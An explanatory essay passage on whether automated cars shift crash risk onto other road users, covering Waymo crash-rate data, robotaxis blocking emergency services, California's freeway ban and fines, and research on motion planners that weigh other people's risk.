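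Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and were in 64 of the 159 crashes. The researchers compared these 64 crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, over about 222 billion miles. They excluded freeways from both sets because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

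| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction is 68 per cent, with a margin of error running from 60 to 75 per cent. Weighting the human crash rates by where Waymo drove changes the reduction only to 67 per cent, even though Waymo drove about a third of its miles in San Francisco, where human drivers have the lowest rate.

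The figures for single cities are less reliable. Austin's is based on only two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. In San Francisco, the human figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. San Francisco's streets probably have more crashes per mile than the surrounding areas, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage there.

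In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The second figure rests on only 13 crashes, and its margin of error runs from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. It therefore doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are rear-ended less often, but it makes a large increase very unlikely.

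Those 13 crashes exclude most of the small bumps that Goodall counted, so Waymo's cars could still attract many minor hits. In the full set of reports, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of every type and severity, or 7.4 per million miles. Even if every one had been a hit from behind, the rear-end rate would be lower than the earlier test cars' 10.4 and about the same as the rate for human drivers in business areas. Across all companies, about 36 per cent of crashes were front-to-rear. If that share holds for Waymo, other vehicles hit its cars from behind fewer than three times per million miles.

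There is therefore little evidence that cautious automated cars generally shift the risk of rear-end crashes onto other drivers. Some test fleets may have done so before 2020. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, may have too, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate without its mileage. On the most cautious reading, Waymo's cars became much less likely to hit the vehicle in front without becoming noticeably more likely to be hit from behind.

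Waymo's car was in front in 13 of these two-vehicle crashes and behind in only 2. Human drivers are in front and behind equally often, since every such crash has one vehicle in each position. The imbalance could mean that Waymo's cars provoke other people into crashing, but it would also appear if Waymo's cars stopped hitting other vehicles and nothing else changed. The same is true of Goodall's finding that 73 per cent of automated crashes were hits from behind. Only the rate per mile, compared with a suitable baseline, can show exported risk.

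Waymo's cars were in 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, but this figure is harder to interpret because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars lower the number of injuries without protecting anyone outside them. Teoh and colleagues consider this drop in injuries a real benefit for the population, but point out that robotaxis could reduce or reverse it by adding traffic. At Waymo's overall crash rate, its cars would be in as many crashes as the human-driven cars they replaced if they drove about three times as many miles.

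The study also has limits that apply to all its figures. Judging which incidents people would report is subjective, although counting every "maybe" as a crash raises Waymo's crash rate. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. The data end in December 2024, before Waymo expanded to freeways and many more cities. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that the reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

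### Harm that leaves no crash in the record

A low crash rate does not rule out many crashes like the one in the ladder example. NHTSA's reporting order covers these crashes, but police records seldom identify a human driver who cut somebody off and drove on, so there is no good rate for human drivers to compare with. A count also does not show which of these crashes are induced risk, meaning that they would not have occurred without the automated system.

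Crash rates don't include delays to emergency services. Just before 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in central Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, a commander of the ambulance service told city committees, according to the Austin Chronicle. The ambulance had to take another route. Robotaxis in the city had already blocked traffic, ignored police officers and illegally passed school buses, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported, but none of these incidents is counted among the two crashes in the table.

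In a July letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". He told developers to concentrate their resources on fixing it and to present their solutions at meetings before the end of the month. The accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, announced that the agency had begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles.

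The letter names no companies and gives no number of incidents, so it can't show how often this happens per mile or whether human drivers do it less. It is still good evidence that the problem extends beyond one city or one software fault. In most of the failures it describes, the car doesn't recognise an emergency. These are dangerous side effects, but they count as exported risk only where a car blocks the road because stopping lowers its own chance of a collision.

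CNN had described a wider range of problems in June. It used government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos to document hundreds of incidents, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site that summarised the investigation. Waymo's cars had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to give way to pedestrians, driven into flooded streets and got in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco residents complained of close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs.

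Robotaxis can take up emergency services' time even when they aren't blocking a road. San Francisco police told CNN that officers often have to help stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out at the end of a ride, and responders sometimes found them drunk and asleep. A human taxi driver would usually wake the passenger. Waymo said it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half, and that the incidents CNN found were a tiny fraction of millions of rides.

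Waymo's reply is reasonable but limited. A collection of complaints doesn't show how often problems occur, and people are more likely to film a robotaxi's mistake than a human driver's. Regular reports of near-misses could provide that rate, but an Arizona bill that would have required companies to submit them did not pass.

A rough calculation shows how much harm these hazards would have to do to cancel the benefit of fewer crashes. Waymo's cars were in 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers in 1.49, a difference of about 1.2. If robotaxis delayed emergency crews one more time per million miles than human drivers do, the average delay would have to do as much harm as 1.2 injury crashes. That seems unlikely for most delays, since crews often find a way round within a minute or two. But a delay on the way to a cardiac arrest or a shooting may lead to a death, and nobody has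 published the rate of such delays or their average length. The calculation also credits the whole difference in injury crashes to better driving, although part of it comes from empty cars.

### Road workers and the freeway ban

The incidents that most resemble shifting risk onto others happened in construction zones. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. It suspended the service in the Bay Area and three other places in May 2026, after a passenger said a car had driven through an active work zone, and a recall followed. Cars entered active construction lanes because the software either prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the work zone, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, which relied on reporting by TechCrunch.

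If the car didn't recognise the row of cones, it had a perception problem, which better cameras or training data may solve. If it swerved away from another vehicle and into the closed lane, it protected itself by moving the danger to people on foot. Better perception would then help only if the software also gave enough weight to the workers' risk. The published account doesn't show which happened, so at most this is probably the closest recorded case of a real automated car doing what the grey car did.

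The problem returned after service resumed. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Interstate 280, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, when police vehicles hold back all the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that the incidents near the Route 101 work site involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The company also paused freeway driving in its other markets. The California halt was the second there that year, according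 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The department and Waymo measured safety differently. A collision count would be zero for the work-zone incidents, and so would a safety penalty that began to rise only on contact. The department acted because workers were in danger and cars kept entering work zones after Waymo had taken corrective action. This approach is better for rare and severe harm, because a regulator that waited for a statistically convincing number of deaths would fail to prevent those deaths.

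### How stopping safely can endanger others

When automated cars block roads, they are often following a sensible rule. If a sensor fails, the software can't make sense of a scene or the car reaches the edge of the area it can handle, the car should enter what engineers call the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, the standards body whose levels of driving automation regulators use, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may leave the traffic lane before stopping, but it may also stop where it is.

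Stopping in the lane often reduces the car's own risk, and on a slow street most drivers will see it in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 25 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but about 97 metres from 100 km/h. A car that has stopped just past a bend on a fast road may therefore be in the path of a driver who can't avoid it. Drivers who see it in time have to change lanes or cross into oncoming traffic, and an ambulance may be unable to get past.

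The word "minimal" hides a choice about whose risk to count. Let $x$ be a place and manner of stopping, including the drive needed to get there. Let $R_e(x)$ be the resulting expected harm to the ego vehicle and $R_j(x)$ the expected harm to party $j$, whether from a crash or from delay. A car could choose its stop in either of two ways:

$$\min_x R_e(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_x\Big[R_e(x)+\sum_j R_j(x)\Big]$$

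Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping at once in the lane has an expected harm of 1 to the car and 5 to others per 10,000 stops, while driving on to a side street has an expected harm of 2 to the car and 1 to others. A rule that minimizes harm to the car chooses the lane, with a total of 6, while a rule that minimizes total harm chooses the side street, with a total of 3. The standard's definition refers to the risk of a crash without limiting it to the car itself, so a designer could minimize total harm and still comply. But a crash measure would omit delay, and a car that can't interpret a scene would probably estimate the risk to others poorly.

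Leaving the lane isn't always better. The Cruise car described earlier was pulling over when it dragged a pedestrian. A car that has lost a sensor may be unable to cross a lane safely. Other people may also be using the space beside the traffic. One cyclist has sued over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymo vehicles blocking a bike lane. The right fallback therefore depends on what has failed and who is nearby.

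When one human driver's car breaks down, other drivers keep going, but cars that run the same software may all stop at once for the same reason. Many of Waymo's cars froze during a widespread power cut in San Francisco. Each stop may have been reasonable on the assumption that other traffic could go round the car, but that assumption fails when the next street is blocked too. Many simultaneous stops can therefore do much more harm than the same number of stops at different times.

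California's new rules deal with what happens after a car has stopped. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, police can now cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, and the company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically mark off an area that a fleet must leave or avoid within two minutes. These rules give the company a reason to care about harm that its cars' sensors may never register. Marking off an area helps during power cuts and large fires, when officials know which streets they need. It helps less when an ambulance is the first to meet a stopped car, because two minutes is a long time for the patient and the car may be unable to move.

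Fines depend on a similar choice of threshold. In July a member of San Francisco's governing board called for penalties on companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The state rule announced in October applies when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (2026). A threshold that long will catch abandoned cars but miss most medically important delays. If a company trained its cars to keep each obstruction under 30 minutes, it could avoid this penalty while still holding up ambulances.

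### Whether a lower total is enough

Regulators have to decide what evidence should allow automated cars on the road. One possible test is net risk, which a new system passes if it lowers total expected harm. A stricter test also forbids risk transfer. If $\Delta H_g$ is the change in expected harm to group $g$, such as pedestrians or car occupants, the two tests are

$$\sum_g \Delta H_g<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta H_g\le 0\ \text{ for every group } g.$$

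Koopman and Widen argue that the first test is not enough if risk moves to vulnerable people. In the hypothetical case described earlier, automated cars save 70 other road users a year but kill 20 more pedestrians. The pedestrians didn't choose the technology, and those who never ride in a car don't benefit from it. Koopman and Widen would treat net risk as one of several requirements, alongside limits on risk transfer and on negligent or unlawful driving, so that no one could use a good average to excuse a persistent danger to one group.

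The reply is that delay also kills people. If a regulator keeps these cars off the road for a year while engineers look for a solution, 20 pedestrians will be saved, but 70 other people will die whom the cars would have saved. Those 70 are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. A rule that no group may become worse off would also block many ordinary safety improvements, since almost any change to a road harms some group if the groups are defined narrowly enough.

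This reply is stronger the more the people who face the added risk also share the gains. Most people walk on some days and ride in cars on others, so a typical resident might accept a higher risk on foot in exchange for a much lower one overall. But a child, or an adult who can't afford a taxi, doesn't get that exchange.

A regulator can also often allow a system where it does well and restrict it where it endangers a particular group, an option the reply leaves out when it considers only deploying everywhere or waiting. California's November order did roughly this by removing Waymo from freeways and leaving its cars on city streets, where the evidence of fewer crashes comes from. Delay is a much stronger objection to a complete ban than to a restriction like this.

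It is well established that Waymo's cars have a much lower total crash rate than human drivers, but existing data can't settle whether they shift risk to vulnerable people. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, one with a pedestrian and one with a motorcyclist. The rate for cyclists was 19 per cent above the human one, but the margin of error runs from 62 per cent below to 269 per cent above. The combined rate for the three groups was about 46 per cent below that of human drivers, which is also compatible with no difference.

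Human drivers would have had only about 2.5 reportable crashes with cyclists over the same distance. Even a record of no crashes would have been weak evidence that the cars were safer, since cars no safer than human drivers would achieve it about 8 per cent of the time by luck. At the human rate, about 30 such crashes would be expected in roughly 600 million miles, enough to detect a change of somewhat more than a third. Companies could hardly ever meet a rule that required them to prove before deployment that no group would be worse off, because most of the necessary miles come from deployment itself. A more practical rule would accept good evidence of a fall in total harm at first, require companies to report mileage and harm separately for each group, and restrict the cars if a group's risk appeared to rise.

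## Motion planners that weigh the risk of other road users

A regulator may have to wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving to learn whether an automated car endangers cyclists, but the car has only a fraction of a second to decide how closely to pass one. In many automated cars, a program called the *motion planner* makes that decision. It generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, scores them, and starts to follow the best. A moment later, it repeats the process from the car's new position. Designers write the scoring rule, so they can decide whose risk it counts.

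### How a planner scores a trajectory

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates a risk for every road user it detects. The planner generates a set of possible trajectories by varying how far the car moves sideways and how fast it travels. A neural network then predicts where each of the other road users will be, as a bell-shaped probability distribution around the most likely path. The chance of a collision at a given moment is the portion of that distribution that the car's body would overlap.

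The risk to road user $i$ from trajectory $u$ is

$$R_i(u)=\max_t\;p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision at time $t$ and $H_i$ is the harm it would do to that person. The planner takes the highest value over the whole trajectory and doesn't add the values up, because a possible collision with a cyclist now and one with the same cyclist a tenth of a second later are largely the same danger.

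Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury. It depends on the change in the person's velocity, $\Delta v$, which the planner computes with the momentum formula given earlier:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, with $c_{\text{area}}$ depending on where the impact falls. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and unprotected people, so the same change in velocity counts as more harmful to a cyclist than to a driver. They deliberately left out age, sex and property damage.

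### Defensive driving as a planning objective

A planner can model other road users in detail and still use the model only to protect its own car. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, started from a piece of advice for human drivers, which is to allow for other people's lapses. Their planner treats traffic as a game in which every road user steers and accelerates so as to keep a cost of its own low. For the first $T_{\text{adv}}$ seconds, the planner assumes that the others are trying to hit the car. After that, it assumes that they behave normally:

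$$\text{cost rate of road user } i=\begin{cases}g_i^{\text{adv}} & \text{for } 0\le t<T_{\text{adv}}\\ g_i^{\text{coop}} & \text{for } T_{\text{adv}}\le t\le T\end{cases}$$

During the hostile phase, $g_i^{\text{adv}}$ includes the squared distance to the car, so an imagined driver does better by coming closer. The planner looks for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody would gain by changing only their own plan, and the car follows its plan from that set.

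Chiu and colleagues simulated a car that meets an oncoming vehicle on a straight road. With no hostile phase, the car stayed near the centre of its lane, because the planner assumed that the other driver would avoid it. With a hostile phase of five seconds, it swerved outwards. A small swerve was enough to keep the imagined attacker from reaching the car before the five seconds were over. At a junction where an oncoming vehicle was turning left and a pedestrian was crossing, one second of imagined hostility made the car accelerate and swerve to the right.

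The planner must keep the car a minimum distance from everyone, including the pedestrian, so the car can't protect itself by driving at someone. But Chiu and colleagues present this constraint as a way to secure the car's own safety, and it doesn't cover a driver behind who has to react to the swerve, or a collision between the turning vehicle and the pedestrian. The plan for the junction also has the pedestrian slowing down, which a real pedestrian might not do.

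Chiu and colleagues compared trajectories and didn't measure anyone's risk, so none of this shows that defensive planning shifts risk onto others. Their method is also much less cautious than older ones that always assume other road users are hostile. Its weakness is that it treats other people as threats to the car, and its score accounts for harm to them only through the minimum distance.

### Four principles in one score

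Geisslinger and colleagues put everybody's risk into the score directly, using four principles. With $N$ road users, including the car itself, the costs are:

- **Total risk:** $J_B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i$, the average risk.
- **Equality:** $J_E=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$, the average difference in risk between two road users.
- **The worst-off:** $J_M=(\max_i H_i)^{\kappa}$ with $\kappa\ge1$, which depends on the greatest possible harm and ignores how likely it is.
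- **Responsibility:** $J_R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_iR_i$, where $r_i$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far road user $i$ is responsible for the danger.

The planner combines them with adjustable weights:

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

The last term makes the planner give less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules, drive heavy vehicles or had more room to avoid the collision. One purpose is to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. Since $r_i$ never reaches 1, nobody's risk drops out altogether. (The paper prints $J_R$ without dividing by $N$. Taken literally, that could reward the planner for endangering a responsible person, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to rule out.)

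The principles can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a car has to pass between a lorry and a cyclist. The numbers below are invented, and risk means expected harm per 10,000 passes.

| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0 | 4 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 5 | 2 |
| Risk to the lorry driver | 0 | 1 |
| Average risk | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Average difference in risk | 3.3 | 2 |
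| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Equalising risk would move the car closer to the lorry, while minimising total risk would move it closer to the cyclist. So would the worst-off principle, because hitting the lorry would be worse for the car's occupant than a collision with the car would be for the cyclist. A planner that counted only the risk to its own car would also pass close to the cyclist, so counting everybody's risk doesn't guarantee that a cyclist gets more room.

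The planner first sets aside trajectories that exceed a *maximum acceptable risk*, then chooses among the rest by weighing risk against comfort and progress. If none remain, it picks from the rejected ones by risk alone. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when no maximum was set but stayed behind when the maximum was one in ten million, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking.

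### The ethical planner against a selfish one

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one with no risk term. They ran all three in 2,000 traffic scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection. Some scenes come from recordings of real traffic, and others are handmade to be dangerous. With equal weights on the principles, the highest risks to the car were about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical one.

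The thesis repeats the comparison with weights from an online survey and adds planners that follow a single principle. The figures below show total harm from the simulated crashes. Third parties are all road users other than the car, including vulnerable ones such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | The car | Third parties | Vulnerable road users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
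| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The selfish planner caused 60 per cent less harm to third parties than the standard one. Avoiding a collision usually helps both sides, as the symmetry condition would suggest. But replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one cut harm to vulnerable road users by a further 56 per cent and increased harm to the car by 6 per cent.

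Under the ethical planner, most of the harm that pedestrians and cyclists escaped shifted to people in other vehicles. Harm to this group, calculated by subtracting vulnerable road users from third parties, rose from 3.16 under the selfish planner to 4.23 under the ethical one. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, while harm to people in the car rose by 0.51. Total harm fell by only 2 per cent, so the ethical planner mostly redistributed it. That may still be worth doing, since cyclists add little danger to the road and have no protection from it.

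Minimising total risk alone did slightly better than the mixture for the car and for third parties as a whole, and slightly worse for vulnerable people, so the additional principles contributed little here. Using the worst-off principle alone led to more harm to vulnerable people than the selfish planner did, probably because it steered the car away from severe but very unlikely collisions and into more likely ones.

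These comparisons rest on few crashes, and the thesis gives no margins of error. One crash can add up to 1 to a person's harm, so a single crash could account for the whole difference of 0.51 in harm to the car. The prediction network is another weakness. Tolksdorf and colleagues used it in their own study, found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence, and replaced those predictions with a simpler model's.

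The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so Geisslinger and colleagues couldn't test the responsibility principle, which depends on how people respond to one another. The fixed paths also distorted the test of the maximum acceptable risk. Tightening that threshold to one in 100,000 cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but tightening it further to one in a million raised harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that cautious cars slowed down and the traffic, unable to react, ran into them. When the planner was published, TUM (2023), Geisslinger's university, said that it had so far tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on a research car.

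### Whether the principles belong together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to the original paper in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, the objection is that Geisslinger and colleagues took some of the principles out of context, and that the principles directly conflict in certain situations.

The second half of the objection is correct, as the lorry and the cyclist show. In some scenes in the thesis, too, the best trajectories under different principles ended more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. But disagreement alone doesn't make it useless to combine principles. People often weigh conflicting aims, and a planner limited to principles that never conflict would probably have just one. The difficulty is that the choice of weights then settles the moral question, and the principles don't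 specify the weights.

The complaint about context applies most clearly to the worst-off principle. Geisslinger and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for a society's basic institutions, where the worst-off are people with poor prospects over a whole life. In the planner, the worst-off person is whoever would suffer most in one conceivable crash, even if that crash is almost certain not to happen. The principle's poor results suggest that the change of context matters in practice.

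Geisslinger surveyed people to set the weights. Participants made nine choices without knowing which road user they would be, an idea also taken from Rawls. Excluding people who had clicked through too fast left 247 participants. Their average weights were 53 per cent for total risk, 35 per cent for the worst-off and 12 per cent for equality. The answers of 81 per cent of them fitted some mixture of the three principles exactly, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. But four-fifths of the participants were men, most of them young and German. Participants also chose between principles without seeing how much harm each would do, and they gave 35 per cent of the weight to the one that performed worst.

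In a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair also argue that the people have to decide whom self-driving cars should save. A vote or survey can give the weights more authority, but voters would need to know how each choice of weights would affect what happens on the road, and the only evidence so far comes from simulations.

### Risk from the other road user's side

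Geisslinger and colleagues' planner computes every collision probability from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this can misjudge the risk for a driver who has less information, for example when the car passes through the driver's blind spot before cutting in. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how severe a collision would be for each side. This seems wrong, because the planner's harm model assigns greater harm to the lighter or unprotected party.

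Let $R_n^{e\leftarrow o}$ be the risk of a collision between the ego car and road user $o$ as it looks from the ego car's side at step $n$ of the plan, and let $R_n^{o\leftarrow e}$ be the risk of the same collision as it looks from the other side. With $N_o$ other road users, the three possible risk costs are

$$J_e=\frac{w}{N_o}\sum_n\sum_o\gamma_nR_n^{e\leftarrow o},\qquad J_a=\frac{w}{N_o}\sum_n\sum_o\gamma_nR_n^{o\leftarrow e},\qquad J_c=\frac{J_e+J_a}{2}.$$

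The factor $\gamma_n$ depends on how far ahead a step lies, and $w$ sets the weight of risk relative to keeping to the route and the target speed. The *egoistic risk cost* $J_e$ is self-referenced, and the *altruistic risk cost* $J_a$ excludes the ego car. The *collective risk cost* $J_c$ is the sum of both sides' risks multiplied by a constant, so it is close to the total-risk principle but has no term for equality.

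To calculate $J_a$, the planner has to estimate how well other people can predict the car's path. It assumes that on average they expect the path the car has planned, with some uncertainty around it. Good models of that uncertainty hardly exist yet, so Tolksdorf and colleagues scaled it by hand to low, moderate and high levels.

The experiments used 683 CommonRoad scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 from recordings of a US highway. Each scene ran seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the collective and altruistic planners. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let it pass. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and dropped back into a larger gap when they couldn't.

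Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the ego car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered that of every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Measured against the collective planner, the egoistic planner cut the ego car's risk cost by 7 or 8 per cent and raised everyone else's by 9 to 29 per cent. The collective planner had little effect on the car's progress. At T-junctions the car covered about 1 per cent less distance than with the egoistic planner, and in merges it covered slightly more when others could predict its movements well.

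### Why pure altruism did worst

The altruistic planner had the highest total risk of the three. It put the car in significantly more danger without consistently reducing others' risk much below the level the collective planner achieved. This is because the altruistic planner gives the car's risk no weight, so it would accept ten more units of risk for the car to reduce others' risk by a tenth of a unit. The collective planner accepts more risk for the car only if that reduces others' risk by at least as much.

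At T-junctions where other road users were highly uncertain about the car, the altruistic car travelled 46 metres on average and the egoistic car 52. The altruistic car was also closer to the nearest vehicle, at 3.6 metres rather than 4.1. Both results would fit a car that waits at the junction while traffic passes close by.

Tolksdorf and colleagues judged total risk by $J_c$, the quantity that the collective planner minimises, so it is unsurprising that no other planner did better. The sizes of the differences between planners are more informative than which planner came first.

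### How far the simulation supports the result

As in the earlier study, the other vehicles didn't react to the car. Real drivers usually brake when a car turns in front of them. That would make the egoistic turn less dangerous than it looked and shrink the collective planner's advantage. But hard braking can also cause a crash farther back, which would increase the advantage. Fixed paths particularly bias the results against the altruistic planner. Geisslinger describes a T-junction scene from the same collection in which the car must turn between two oncoming vehicles or be hit by the vehicle behind. A real driver behind would normally stop, so giving way may be much safer than it appears in the simulation.

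Because the vehicles kept to fixed paths, the car couldn't have caused a collision between two of them, and the risk costs also leave such collisions out. A better test would need traffic that reacts and a cost for crashes among third parties. Computing that cost would take a lot of work, since 20 other vehicles form 190 pairs in addition to the 20 that include the car. It isn't obvious which planner this test would favour. The collective car cuts in front of people less often, which should prevent some of these crashes, but it also stops for them more often and may cause other crashes behind it.

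The hand-set uncertainty matters because the collective planner behaves more boldly when it rates the car as predictable. In a real car, an estimate that was too low would send it into the narrow gap in front of a driver who hadn't seen it. The planner's advantage in total risk was greatest at low uncertainty, where a mistaken estimate would also do the most damage. Each simulated scene used the same uncertainty level for everyone, so none had an attentive driver next to a distracted one. The scenes also didn't include a driver who confidently expected the car to give way when it had planned to go. Such a driver would be making a wrong prediction, which can't be represented by widening the uncertainty around the right one.

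The study provides less evidence about vulnerable people than its percentages might suggest. To keep the two sides comparable, Tolksdorf and colleagues used nearly the same severity calculation for both, so the results mostly reflect how well road users can predict one another. They expect a fuller calculation to make the two sides' risks differ more. T-junctions also made up 80 per cent of the scenes, and the printed formula for the overall averages multiplies each group's total by the size of the group. If they applied that formula literally, T-junctions would account for about 97 per cent of the weight.

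The percentages are also the planner's own risk estimates, not crash counts. In Geisslinger's thesis, the ethical planner's average estimated risk to the car was 49 per cent higher than the selfish planner's, but the harm to the car from crashes was only 6 per cent higher. The direction of Tolksdorf and colleagues' result is plausible because it agrees with the earlier study and with how the cost function works. The exact trade-off between the car's risk and other people's could easily be different on a real road.

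### What buyers want

Buyers may not want a car that trades their own risk against other people's, even on terms this favourable. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published surveys about self-driving cars that must choose between killing their passengers and killing other people. Klampfer (2022) summarises such research in *Ethical and Political Dilemmas of Programming Autonomous Vehicles*, writing that people would like others to travel in cars that minimise total harm but would rather use cars that put passengers first. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have an incentive to build planners that favour passengers.

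Later evidence is a little more encouraging. Geisslinger's participants gave most weight to total risk, and Tolksdorf and colleagues cite work by Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl in which human drivers accepted some risk to themselves to benefit others. Neither finding contradicts the 2016 result. Unlike buyers, Geisslinger's participants didn't know whether they would be in the car. Drivers who leave a cyclist more room accept a slightly higher risk, which is a much smaller sacrifice than dying in place of a stranger. Buyers might tolerate an 8 per cent increase in a small risk even if they would refuse a car that could sacrifice them, but these studies don't test that.

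Klampfer treats the preference for passenger-first cars as a coordination problem that society could solve by restricting what consumers can buy. As in the transfer game, buyers who each protect themselves might all end up less safe than if nobody could buy a passenger-first car. Tolksdorf and colleagues' figures fit this description, since other vehicles gained more than the car lost, but Geisslinger found that people in other vehicles also suffered more harm under the ethical planner. If that result held up, the restriction would make motorists as a group less safe and pedestrians and cyclists safer, so the case for it would depend on fairness to people outside cars. A restriction could also reduce safety if it put people off automated cars that were safer than the ones they drive now.

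Buyers would find it hard to check whether a car's planner was ethical or selfish. Geisslinger found that the two planners' trajectories looked almost the same in any single scene, and that the difference appeared only over many scenes. Crash records might eventually reveal it. A car that favours its occupants has most to gain from staying away from lorries, so its crashes with lorries should fall faster than its other crashes. That pattern would be a reason to examine the software, but it wouldn't prove selfishness, because lorries may be easier to detect and predict than cyclists.

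## Teaching several agents to respect each other's safety

A motion planner can weigh a cyclist's risk because its designers wrote that risk into its scoring rule. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such rule, so protection for others has to come from its rewards, the harms counted toward its safety limits, or a filter that overrides its choices. Researchers have tried all three.

### A reward for what others can still do

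Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded an agent for how it leaves things for whoever comes next. They have in mind something like a kitchen that students share. One agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies and act only after it has finished. The learner's reward is

$$r(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues}\\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2F(s') & \text{if the task ends in } s'\end{cases}$$

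where $r_1$ is its own reward and $F(s')$ measures the others' prospects in the state $s'$ that it leaves behind. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much each part counts.

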